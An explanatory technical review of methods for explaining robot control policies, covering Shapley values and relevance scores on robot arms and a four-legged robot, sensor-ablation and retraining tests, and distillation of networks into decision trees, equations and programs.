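Sarpong and Commey list alternative baselines, including the average input and random samples from the training data. The average may be a posture the robot never takes. For example, if an arm bends its elbow to the left in half of its recordings and to the right in the other half, the average is a straight arm. To explain a sudden swerve, an engineer could instead use the readings from just before it as the baseline. Integrated gradients would then divide the change in torque among the sensor readings.

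### Sensors that share information

In the two-joint arm described earlier, the joint angles and the target's position determine the fingertip's offset from the target. Occlusion changes one of these readings without changing the others, so the network receives a combination that could never occur, such as a straight elbow with the fingertip in a position that requires a bent one. Its output for such an input may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Integrated gradients has the same problem. The arm's network receives the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (1, 0) at 0 degrees and (0, 1) at 90 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.5, 0.5), which is not the cosine and sine of any angle.

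With Shapley values, the choice of $v(S)$ determines how the method treats shared information. In these three versions, $X$ stands for a random set of readings:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right], \quad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\right], \quad v_{\text{causal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S)\right].$$

The marginal version fills in the missing inputs $\bar S$ from recorded readings, regardless of the known ones. The conditional version uses values that usually accompany the known ones. The causal version treats the known quantities as if someone had physically set them, an operation written $do$, so only the quantities they affect change. According to Sarpong and Commey, the first two agree only when the inputs are independent.

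In this example, a joint angle fully determines the fingertip's offset. Both readings are 1 unit above their average, and the network's torque equals only one of them. The table lists the angle's score first, then the offset's.

| Version | Torque equals the offset | Torque equals the angle |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Causal | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

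Marginal values show which reading the network uses, which helps an engineer who wants to know what happens if a sensor breaks. Causal values also credit the angle for causing the offset, which is closer to explaining how the arm came to move. Conditional values can credit a reading that the network doesn't use and that doesn't affect anything it does use.

*Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (Remman and Lekkas, 2021) applied Shapley values to a lever-moving task, and only some of the results agreed with intuition. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) then compared the two kinds of Shapley values on a real arm that had learned to move a lever to a target angle. The arm's policy had eight inputs: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and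 vertical distance to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its outputs moved the shoulder, elbow and wrist and opened or closed the gripper. The background readings came from recordings of 15 test runs.

The causal version also requires the user to specify which inputs affect which. Remman and colleagues put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper and the two distances, and finally the lever's current angle. They knew that parts of this order were wrong, because the target angle affects none of the other inputs and the joints needn't affect the gripper's opening, but the software required every input to have a place in the order. Still, both versions gave the target angle about the same scores.

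When the arm pushed the lever, the joint angles received more credit under the causal values, and the two distances received more under the marginal values. The difference was largest when the arm pulled the lever, with the distances accounting for over half of the total marginal scores for the shoulder, elbow and gripper commands. This is the pattern to expect from the table above if the network relied on the distances, since the joint angles determine where the end-effector is.

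Remman and colleagues conclude that causal values can agree better with human intuition, but their grasping example fits this less well. When the gripper closed on the lever, the lever's current angle had the lowest causal value of all the inputs, although it should matter a lot for deciding how to grasp. They suspect that some of its credit went to inputs earlier in the causal order, so the ranking may reflect their assumptions as much as the network. A fixed order also doesn't fit a control loop well, because the arm moves the lever and the lever's new angle then influences how the arm moves next.

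## What has this tracing shown about robot arms and legged robots?

Kim and Choi applied their adapted relevance rules to four robot arms to find out how much each policy relied on its camera and on its joint sensors. Yu and colleagues ranked the sensor readings of a four-legged robot and then trained new policies without the low-ranked ones. Both sets of scores look plausible, but Yu and colleagues tested theirs much more rigorously.

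### Cameras and joint sensors on robot arms

Three of Kim and Choi's arms were simulated. One had two joints and had to reach one of four targets. The others had seven joints each and had to push a peg into a hole or open a door with a hook. The fourth robot was a real Baxter, a two-armed research robot, which had to bring a block in its right hand to its left hand. Its policy received no readings from the left arm, so it could locate the target only through the camera.

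The first layers of each network turned the camera image into a list of feature points, each with two image coordinates. The later layers combined these points with the joint readings and output the torques. Kim and Choi trained the networks with guided policy search, in which an optimiser finds good movements for a few training conditions and the network learns to reproduce them from sensor readings. Each simulated task had four training conditions.

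| Task | Share of relevance: image | Share of relevance: arm's own readings | Highlighted image regions that seem irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, simulated | 20% | 80% | Top middle and bottom right |
| Peg insertion, simulated | 60% | 40% | Top of the desk |
| Door opening, simulated | 30% | 70% | Several, scoring higher than the relevant regions |
| Reaching, Baxter | 35% | 65% | Top right and bottom |

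These shares are approximate averages over a whole movement. They are hard to compare between tasks because the two-joint arm also received the position and velocity of its end-effector, which the peg-insertion arm did not. Positions generally mattered most among the arm's own readings, and velocities mattered least in all four tasks. Kim and Choi report that their three attribution methods agreed on the general pattern, but they give the shares from all three only for door opening.

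The shares also changed during a movement: the image had a large share at the first time step and the joint positions a small one, but the image's share fell quickly and the joint positions' share became the larger. Kim and Choi explain that joint readings can't show where the target is at the start, so the network needs the image to choose among the movements it has learned. Once the arm is moving, they say, its posture shows which movement it is carrying out. This makes sense for the reaching tasks but is less convincing for peg insertion, where the arm started from four different positions. If the joint angles differed between these positions, the network could have used the joint readings to distinguish them from the first step.

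Kim and Choi also moved the target during a run. The share of the joint positions dropped suddenly, the shares of the image and the velocities rose, and the earlier pattern returned after several steps. They conclude that the network uses velocities for large movements far from the target and positions for fine movements near it.

The conclusion about velocities is doubtful. The relevance rule multiplies each input by a weight, so a reading near zero gets a score near zero, as the joint angle did in the earlier example of a moved zero mark. An arm that slows down near its target and speeds up when the target jumps would produce much the same pattern as Kim and Choi found. Their other two methods don't rule this out, because one also multiplies by the input, and they added that step to the other to make the comparison fair.

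### Why was the background relevant?

The harder simulated tasks had more highlighted regions that seemed to have nothing to do with the task, yet the arms succeeded at all of them. Kim and Choi conclude that a policy doesn't need to use the relevant parts of an image to succeed. There are at least three possible reasons for the highlighting:

- The network may have learned a shortcut. With only four training conditions, a shadow on the desk could be enough to tell them apart. Such a policy would probably fail in a different room.
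- The background may supply a constant. If a feature point always falls on the same spot of the desk, with a coordinate of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5, it adds 0.4 to the next unit in every image. The relevance rule gives it credit, although it carries no information about the target.
- The scores may simply be wrong.

An engineer could cover the highlighted region and run the arm again, then repeat the run with an equally large region covered elsewhere. If covering the highlighted region did no more harm than covering the other one, the scores would be misleading. If it did more harm, the engineer could replace the highlighted region with the same part of an image from a run with a different target. The arm would still reach the right target if the region looked the same in every run, but would move towards the wrong one if the policy was using the region as a shortcut. Kim and Choi do not report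 running either test.

In a more recent study, *GRAF-VLA*, Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) traced the actions of Evo-1, a vision-language-action model, on 50 simulated manipulation tasks. Their heat maps also highlighted irrelevant corners of the image. They divided each image into 256 patches and blanked the 10% with the highest heat-map scores, reselecting them each time the model planned its next movements. The robot succeeded in 18.8% of runs, compared with 65.8% when they blanked the same number of random patches. When they kept only the top 30% of patches, it succeeded in 47.8% of runs, compared with 12.6% when they kept random ones.

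The heat maps as a whole therefore identified regions that the model needed. But Agrawal and colleagues blanked the corners together with the gripper and the objects, so this test doesn't show whether the model needed the corners. They attribute the corners' appearance in the heat maps to a known property of vision transformers, the kind of network that processes Evo-1's images, which store information about the whole image in the positions of patches that show little of interest. If that is right, a corner can be important to the computation even though nothing visible in it matters. Blanking only the corners should then do little harm, because blanking removes a patch's content but leaves its position available for storage. Kim and Choi's arms used a different kind of network, so this explanation probably doesn't apply to them.

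### Which sensors does a four-legged robot need?

Yu and colleagues wanted to know which readings a robot could do without. They simulated the A1, a robot about the size of a small dog, and used reinforcement learning to train it to get up after a fall, trot and bound. Its policies received nine kinds of readings. Five described the legs: joint angles, joint velocities, joint torques, foot positions and foot contacts. The other four were the body's position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity.

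Joint angles, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity accounted for about 80% of the total importance of the nine kinds of reading. As with the arms, the most important reading changed during a movement. Orientation mattered most while the robot was rolling over, and joint angles while it was standing up. Yu and colleagues also trained trotting and bounding policies on uneven ground with blocks up to 3 centimetres high, and at one, two and five strides per second. The same four kinds of reading were again the most important.

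The 80% leaves out a clock signal that the trotting and bounding policies also received, which marked the current point in the stride. Without it, the robot couldn't learn a regular gait. Yu and colleagues excluded it from the ranking because they were studying sensor feedback. When they included it, it accounted for 28% of the importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any kind of sensor reading. If the top four kinds of reading still made up 80% of the remainder, their share of the total would be about 58% in trotting and 50% in bounding.

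Yu and colleagues used zero as the baseline for every reading, which may also have affected the ranking. A standing robot's knees are bent, so some of its joint angles are far from zero, while its joint velocities are often close to zero.

Then they trained some new policies with only the highest-ranked readings for each skill, and others with only the five low-ranked kinds of reading. The table compares both sets with the original policies.

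| Skill | Readings kept | Average performance with these readings | Result with the five low-ranked kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting up | Joint angles, orientation | 94.7% of the original | Similar performance, but training succeeded much less often |
| Trotting | Joint angles, orientation, linear velocity | 99.1% | 11.7% of the original on forward velocity |
| Bounding | All four | 93.7% | 5.9% of the original on forward velocity |

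Each average combines five measures, such as energy use and heading accuracy, over ten test scenarios. Yu and colleagues report that the new policies also worked despite uncertainty in the sensors, the surroundings and the robot's own dynamics. Using only the readings kept for bounding, the robot learned two more gaits, pacing at 0.46 metres per second and galloping at 1.57.

However, Yu and colleagues started training the new policies from a few hand-picked poses suited to each skill, whereas the original policies started from random poses. The better starting poses may have made up for some of the missing readings.

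All of these results come from simulation. A real A1 has no sensor that directly measures the body's linear velocity, so software has to estimate it from leg movement and the body's acceleration. An engineer who removed the low-ranked sensors would still depend on that estimate.

### What the old network used and what a new one needs

Retraining is better evidence than agreement between attribution methods, because it could have contradicted the scores. If the robot had trotted well using only the low-ranked readings, the ranking would have been of little use for choosing sensors. Agreement between methods couldn't have revealed the possible error about velocities in Kim and Choi's scores.

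But retraining shows what a new policy needs, which may differ from what the old one used. Suppose the original trotting policy had relied heavily on foot positions. A new policy could trot just as well without them by working them out from the joint angles, but the original robot might still fall over if its foot-position readings failed. Yu and colleagues found that the readings they kept for getting up were correlated to some degree with all the others, which may be why some policies learned to get up using only the low-ranked readings.

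Scrambling an input to a trained policy may give a different picture of that input's importance than retraining the policy without it. In *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), a humanoid robot's policy copies a reference motion, which it receives through two encoders (networks that summarise the motion as a list of numbers). One encoder uses wavelets, which describe rhythms at different speeds, and the other has no preset structure. Scrambling the wavelet encoder's output barely changed the average error in the joint angles, from 0.2035 to 0.2036 radians. Scrambling the other encoder's output raised it to 0.2225, as much as scrambling both. The trained policy therefore relied mainly on the unstructured encoder. But a policy trained with only the wavelet encoder could also follow the motion, so a retraining test might have suggested that the unstructured encoder was unnecessary. On a four-legged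 robot, the policy relied on the wavelet encoder instead.

*Representation Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms in Robotic Environments* (Taghian Jazi, 2022) also checked attribution scores by retraining, using two simulated runners, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. For HalfCheetah, relevance propagation gave the highest scores to the torso and the back thigh, and new policies did much worse when Taghian Jazi hid the readings from either. The front foot was an exception, because its score was higher than its effect on the new policies justified. The scores came from networks structured like the robot's body, while the new policies were ordinary fully connected networks. The comparison therefore shows how useful each body part's readings are for the task, but not whether the scores were right about the original network.

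An engineer choosing sensors for a new robot should therefore retrain the policy without the ones that seem unnecessary. To find out what happens when a sensor fails on a robot already in use, it makes more sense to scramble that sensor's readings and run the existing policy.

### Effects over a whole movement

Kim and Choi, like Yu and colleagues, scored the network's output one moment at a time and averaged the scores. But a small change in one action can ruin a task, and the robot can sometimes correct a large one. Agrawal and colleagues compared their scores with simpler ones taken from the network's attention weights, which control how information passes between parts of the network. Blanking the top 20% of patches changed the next planned movements slightly more when the patches were chosen by the simpler scores. In complete runs with 30% of patches blanked, however, the robot still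 succeeded at least 17% of the time with the simpler scores, and only 6.6% of the time with Agrawal and colleagues' scores. On a second set of tasks, using the simpler scores did more damage when a small fraction of patches was blanked. Agrawal and colleagues had tuned their own method on this kind of test, but had not tuned the simpler one.

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) scored inputs by their effect on whether the robot completed its task. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, another vision-language-action model, on 30 simulated tasks and divided each movement into three to six phases. They replaced an input, such as the wrist camera image, with an average image during chosen phases, then let the robot continue to the end. From the results, they calculated Shapley values for task success instead of for a torque.

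The most important input changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In tasks that tested spatial reasoning, the wrist camera mattered early and the robot's readings of its own posture mattered later, much as Kim and Choi had found. But this shift from vision to joint sensors is not a general rule, because in tasks that tested the handling of different objects, the external camera became more important towards the end.

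Kim and Park checked their ranking by replacing the top-ranked inputs and measuring how much success the robot lost. Their ranking, which uses Shapley values, scored 0.810, compared with 0.670 for a ranking by immediate change in the action and 0.278 for a random one. Replacing one input in one phase at a time gave a ranking that scored 0.780, which was not clearly worse, and this method needs far fewer runs. With five phases and four inputs, the Shapley values need 2,688 runs per task. At one minute per run on a real robot, that would take about 45 hours.

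The tracing also showed that some inputs can stand in for others. In pairs of inputs that partly duplicated each other, the later input contributed about 3.3 times as much to success when the earlier one had been replaced. An engineer who disables one sensor at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that neither sensor in such a pair matters.

Policies that do the same tasks can depend on different inputs. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked two vision-language-action models from using either the images or the written prompt as the models computed their actions. Without the images, π0.5's success rates on four sets of simulated tasks fell from at least 93.5% to between 0 and 4%. Without the prompt, it did about as well as before on three of the sets, but its success rate fell to 39% on the fourth. The other model, OpenVLA, failed every run without the prompt but succeeded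 in 1 to 44% of runs without the images.

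## Can the network be replaced by a policy that people can read?

Attribution scores show how strongly each sensor reading influenced a torque at one moment, but not the rule that turned the readings into the torque. If a readable policy controlled the robot as well as the network does, engineers could use it instead and would no longer have an opaque policy to explain.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin recommends readable models for all high-stakes decisions. She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and its users can't tell when it is wrong.

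The argument also depends on readable models performing about as well as opaque ones. Rudin argues that they do, at least for structured data with meaningful features. For example, three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial model that uses more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more by understanding the results and correcting the data.

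These are single predictions about a person or a cable. A robot's controller acts many times a second, and each error changes what it senses next, so a small loss of accuracy could make the robot fall. But joint angles and velocities are structured data with meaningful features, so Rudin's claim should apply to robots that rely on them.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one reading with a threshold, until it reaches a leaf that holds an action. Saulières lists 34 works that train a readable policy to imitate an opaque one, and half of them use decision trees.

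The best-known method is VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works as follows:

1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Draw a training sample from the records, favouring states where a wrong action would cost the most, and train a tree on it.
3. Run the tree, record the states that the tree visits, and label each one with the action the network would have taken there.
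4. Add these to the records and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

The chance of drawing a state in step 2 is proportional to

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the difference between the network's expected return and the return after the worst possible action. Suppose a paddle has to hit a ball. While the ball is far away, the expected return might be 10 with the network's action and 9.9 with the worst one, so the weight is 0.1. Just before the ball arrives, the worst action might lower the return to 0, so the weight is 10. The tree therefore sees the second state 100 times as often in training. It can spend its limited number of questions on critical states.

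In the video game Pong, VIPER's tree of 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) won every point, as the network did. A tree trained without VIPER's weights needed 7,967 nodes to play as well. For cart-pole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, a tree with one question and two leaves got a perfect score.

Computing the weights requires a value of $Q$ for every possible action, which is easy to get for three paddle movements but not for torques. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) therefore used the version without weights for simulated robots.

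Trees are also easier to check and repair. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the readings from Pong could change before the policy chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a network, the program by Katz and colleagues described earlier took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. Using a similar check in a simpler version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues found that the tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They located the bad decision, added one question at the top of the tree, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Nobody has made a similar repair for KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups.

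### Why 99% agreement can mislead

Suppose a tree chooses the same action as the network in 99% of states. If its errors are independent, the chance that it matches the network for 500 steps in a row, or ten seconds at 50 steps per second, is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066,$$

or about 0.7%. Even at 99.9% agreement the chance is only 61%.

Most deviations may be harmless, but a single one can ruin a run. Bastani and colleagues give an example that resembles a corridor. The largest reward is through a door near the left end, so the expert walks left and turns at the door. A policy that always walks left differs from the expert in only one state, but it misses the door and earns nothing. It does worse than a policy that always walks right, which agrees with the expert in only one state but reaches a reward almost as large at the other end.

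If engineers train the tree only on the network's own runs, a deviation can also take the tree to states that were not in its training data, where the 99% no longer applies. The same happens with policies cloned from demonstrations. VIPER's third step addresses this by collecting states from the tree's runs. Kohler and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that copying the network only on states from its own runs produced worse policies, on simple control tasks and on simulated robots.

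The theory behind VIPER gives an upper bound on the lost return. For a run of $T$ steps and an average training error $\varepsilon$, the loss is at most about

$$T\varepsilon \quad\text{with weights, and}\quad u\,T\varepsilon \quad\text{without them,}$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can cost. If the pole can fall at any moment and end the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second bound grows with the square of the run's length. The comparison flatters the weights somewhat, because the first $\varepsilon$ already includes them. The guarantee also doesn't strictly cover decision trees, since their training is not the kind of optimisation that the proof assumes.

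A larger surrogate doesn't necessarily match the network's choices more often. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) copied a network that reconfigures a power grid. A tree with 199 nodes chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of states, but a collection of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes did so in only 63.3%.

Agreement is harder to define for torques, which almost never match exactly. Researchers can report the average error instead, but a policy with a low average error can still make a large error at a critical moment. The most direct test is to let the readable policy control the robot and compare its return with the network's.

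### Programs and equations

Engineers have written readable controllers for a century, and some researchers search for new ones of the same kind. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for one to drive a simulated racing car. They supplied a template that allowed conventional control formulas and if-then conditions, and an automated search filled in the conditions and numbers. Searching by lap reward alone worked poorly, so they first trained a network and then looked for the program whose actions were closest to the network's. As in VIPER, they kept extending this comparison to states that only the new program reached, such as those just before it drove into a wall.

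The resulting rule for acceleration uses two of the car's 29 sensors:

$$a_t = 3.97\,(g - n_t) + 0.01\sum_{k=0}^{4}(g - n_{t-k}) + 48.79\,(n_{t-1} - n_t).$$

Here $n_t$ is the engine speed, and the target $g$ is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The first term moves the engine towards the target speed, the second corrects errors that persist, and the third damps sudden changes. Readers can see that the car aims for a lower engine speed when it is off the centre line. The reason for a target of 0.44 rather than 0.46 is less obvious and depends on the search and the network it imitated.

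The program completed laps but did not perform as well as the network. However, it drove more smoothly, coped better with sensor noise and transferred more easily to new tracks. Verma and colleagues attribute the smoother driving to the template's restrictions, which may also have prevented the program from learning quirks of the training track.

Landajuela and colleagues (2021) searched for equations directly. A neural network proposes short equations, a simulator tests each one as the controller, and the network learns to propose more like the best ones. *Deep symbolic regression* (2019) introduced this kind of search for fitting equations to data and suggested control policies as a future use. For robots with several joints, Landajuela and colleagues started from a trained controller network and replaced its outputs with equations one at a time. Their equations outperformed seven deep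 reinforcement learning algorithms on average across eight control tasks. This is good evidence for Rudin's view, although the tasks were standard simulations.

Some tasks need only a few rules. For Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up, *BASIL* (2025) evolved a policy with three rules and seven conditions. Its average return was −75.1, meaning it took about 75 steps to swing up.

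### Describing a ship's controller

Løver and colleagues (2021) tried several explanation methods, including trees with linear formulas at the leaves, on a network that docks a simulated ship. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, studied these trees in more detail. The network has two layers of 400 units. It receives nine readings, such as the distance to the berth and to the nearest obstacle, and sets the force of three thrusters and the angle of two. In the tree, each leaf has five formulas, one per output:

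$$y = \sum_f a_f x_f + C.$$

The tree had 681 leaves and therefore about 34,000 coefficients, compared with about 166,000 parameters in the network. The tree's average error was between 7.6% and 9.3% of each output's range. When the tree steered the ship, it failed about 3% more often than the network.

However, Gjærum and colleagues intended the tree to describe the network, which kept control of the ship. The leaf's formula gives each reading's share of the output:

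$$I_f = \frac{a_f x_f}{\sum_j |a_j x_j|}.$$

These shares take almost no time to compute, so an operator can watch them live. But they leave out the questions that led to the leaf. Suppose the ship is close to the quay, which leads to a leaf that sets a constant force of 20 kilonewtons. The distance to the quay is the reason for the force, but no reading gets a share because the leaf's formula contains only the constant $C$.

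The tree and the network behaved most differently on runs where the network failed. The tree is therefore probably least reliable as a description of the network when an accident investigator would need it. Gjærum and colleagues suggest using such disagreement to alert whoever is supervising the ship.

A follow-up by Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, made the tree test the ship's position first, then obstacles, then speed. This order resembles how conventional guidance systems work. A tree with 312 leaves now had average errors of about 1% to 2%, and one with 100 leaves about 2% to 3%. The network still docked better, so neither tree was ready to replace it.

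Even a surrogate that matches the network perfectly in normal use can misrepresent how the network works. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because these correlate with race, a surrogate could reproduce the model's predictions using race, which the model doesn't use. The same problem arises in robots because their sensors provide overlapping information. A decision tree might use a joint angle to set a torque, while the network uses the fingertip's position. Their outputs would match until the sensor for one of these readings failed.

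The same caution applies to proofs. Bastani and colleagues found that the original network for simple Pong hit the ball that their tree missed, although the network may have had other faults. A proof that the repaired tree never loses is valuable if the tree plays, but it does not guarantee anything about the network.

### Small networks with a readable structure

Another approach keeps the neural network but makes it small enough to study unit by unit. Lechner and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 19 control neurons to keep a car in its lane by imitating human drivers. *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes the network's sparse wiring, which follows that of the worm *C. elegans* and passes signals from sensory neurons through intermediate and command neurons to motor neurons.

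Researchers can then try to work out what each neuron does. In an earlier circuit that balanced a pendulum, *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018) identified four neurons that kept the pendulum from falling to the left and four that kept it from falling to the right. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) found a neuron in a lane-keeping network that gave finer control when the car was to the right of the lane's centre. People have to infer what the neurons do from their activity, so such networks are harder to read than a short program.

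The 19 neurons also get their input from a separate image-processing network, which turns camera images of the road into features and remains opaque.

*Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) replaced the whole controller with a circuit of simple logic operations. The circuit's returns were competitive with those of deep networks on five simulated robots, including a humanoid. Because the connections are sparse, engineers can trace which sensor readings influence an action. This doesn't tell them the rule the controller follows, but it's an unusually good result for a robot as complex as a humanoid.

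### Programs written by language models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly asked language models to write controllers. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, gave a model a description of a game's inputs and possible moves, ran the program it wrote, and showed it the result so that it could revise the program. In Pong, an early version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model changed the target to the height expected five frames later,

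$$\hat{y} = y + 5\,v_y,$$

and narrowed the margin within which the paddle stayed still. The score rose from −8 to +18, out of a possible 21. A network trained for 20 million steps scored higher on Pong and two other games, but the programs scored higher on the remaining three.

For simulated robots, the language model wrote a list of quantities to calculate, such as the body's posture and the asymmetry between its limbs. A random search then found the weights that turned these quantities into torques. HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, covered 213 metres in 1,000 steps, with a return of 3,959. The humanoid ended up 44 centimetres behind its starting point but still had a return of 473, because the reward also includes points for every step in which the robot stays upright.

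Ahmed and colleagues compared their programs on these robots with only one neural network method, using published results. That method was a weak baseline because its return on HalfCheetah was −1.3, whereas networks in other studies have reached several thousand.

Other results are mixed. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) also showed the model images of the controller's behaviour, and their controllers matched a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on two control tasks. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports lower average reward than neural networks but better results on safety measures. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), every program had fewer than 35 lines, short enough to read in a few minutes.

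### What does readability cost?

The table compares readable policies with the networks they imitated. The two HalfCheetah rows used different networks, so their returns are comparable only within a row. The results from *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) are for trees limited to a size of 1,024.

| Task | Readable policy | Its result | Network's result | Source |
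|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Tree, 3 nodes | 200 | 200 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Pong, from positions and speeds | Tree, 769 nodes | 21 | 21 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Landing a spacecraft | Tree, size up to 1,024 | 233 | 149 | *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* |
| HalfCheetah | Tree, 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 | Bastani and colleagues |
| HalfCheetah | Tree, size up to 1,024 | 5,023 | 8,898 | *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* |
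| Docking a ship | Linear model tree, 681 leaves | About 3% more failures | – | Gjærum and colleagues |

Rudin's claim holds up well on the simple tasks. The spacecraft tree beat its network, but that network was weak, scoring below the return of 200 that usually counts as solving the task. On HalfCheetah, the tree that nearly matched its network was very large, and the smaller tree lost 44% of the return.

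Kohler and colleagues found a similar pattern across about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and very small networks. The policies almost always matched the original networks on simple control tasks, but on average fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. The averages include trees with only a handful of nodes, so they understate how well the best readable policies perform. Some fairly readable policies reached the researchers' passing score of 3,000 on HalfCheetah. No form was best on every task. A small neural network gave the best compromise for landing the spacecraft, and a tree did for Pong.

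Decision trees may perform worse than networks partly because they are trained to imitate them. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains trees directly on the reward to avoid the information lost in imitation.

A tree with a fixed action at each leaf can also strain the hardware, because it jumps between actions as the readings cross its thresholds. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that balanced a simulated pendulum with at most seven checks per decision, but so jerkily that it could wear out a real motor. Linear formulas at the leaves reduce the jumps, though the ship's thrusters still changed abruptly whenever the tree switched leaves.

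### How large is too large?

Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can hold seven items in mind at once, give or take two. The one-question cart-pole tree and the racing car's acceleration rule are within or near that limit. The HalfCheetah tree has 9,757 nodes, which would fill 195 pages at 50 nodes per page.

A person can still follow a single decision in such a tree. If it were perfectly balanced, each path would have at most 13 questions. An investigator could check why the robot produced a particular torque, but 0.02 seconds later the robot may be at another leaf, with another path to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly points out that a computer can trace large VIPER trees but people can't do the calculations themselves. By this standard, none of the ship-docking trees can be understood as a whole, as their developers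 acknowledge.

Summarizing a tree's tests helps readers a little. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) contain about 1,800 tests per agent, and 18% of them concern the distance to the nearest target. Like an attribution score, this percentage shows how much the policy uses an input, but not what the policy will do.

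*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible performance for their size, so some are larger than they need to be. Equations can also be hard to interpret. A purely linear policy for HalfCheetah, which maps 17 readings to six torques, has 102 coefficients, and few people could predict a stride from them.

Kohler and colleagues used no human readers to measure readability. They measured the size of each policy when written as a program and the time a computer needs to make one decision with it. The two measures rank policies differently because a tree can be long but quick to use, whereas a small neural network is compact but must be computed in full for every decision. Which measure matters depends on whether someone wants to check one action or approve the whole policy.

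Readable policies are most clearly limited when the input is a camera image. A question such as "is pixel 4,012 brighter than 0.3?" is easy to read but means nothing to a person, because the same pixel may show a hand in one frame and a table in the next. All the Pong trees and programs described above received positions and speeds that other software had extracted from the screen. None of Kohler and colleagues' policies solved Seaquest, even with the image reduced to 180 numbers.

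Engineers can put an object detector in front of a readable policy. *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) did this for a video game, where an equation scored 3,250 and the network it learned from scored 3,000. On a similar game that neither had been trained on, the equation scored 1,950 and the network at most 150. But more complex games needed longer equations, and the detector remained opaque. If a robot's detector labels a shadow as a kerb, a readable policy will show that the robot turned to avoid a kerb, but not that the detector was wrong.

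Among the robots that compete with people, Swift is a plausible candidate for a readable controller because its control network doesn't process raw images. But Swift beat the best human time by only half a second, so a readable controller could lose little performance before losing that lead. Vision-language-action models seem out of reach for now because they have no obvious point where a short program could take over.

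## How can behaviour be explained over a whole task?

When a robot's gripper moves left and several objects lie to its left, the movement doesn't reveal which object the robot will pick up. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use this example in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* to argue that explanations of single movements are often ambiguous. An attribution score might show that the camera mattered more than the elbow sensor, and a readable policy would show the rule that produced the movement. Neither shows what the movement was for or what would have happened if the gripper had gone right. To find out, engineers need information about consequences, which they can get from rollouts or estimates of the return.

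### Which moments mattered?

Most of a long recording is dull. A self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour and then make one decision that matters. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, cut such recordings down to the critical states, which they find from the gap between the best and worst action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, so the gap is large just before the exit. The gap is small in a city, where the next turning is often nearly as good. If a policy always takes the action with the highest value, $I(s)$ is the same quantity that VIPER uses to weight its training data.

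Amir and Amir summarised a policy that played a version of Pac-Man by running 50 simulated games and keeping five clips of 40 steps each, taken from around the most important states. These clips can be very similar. A second version of the algorithm therefore compares each new clip with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, which leaves room for less important but different situations.

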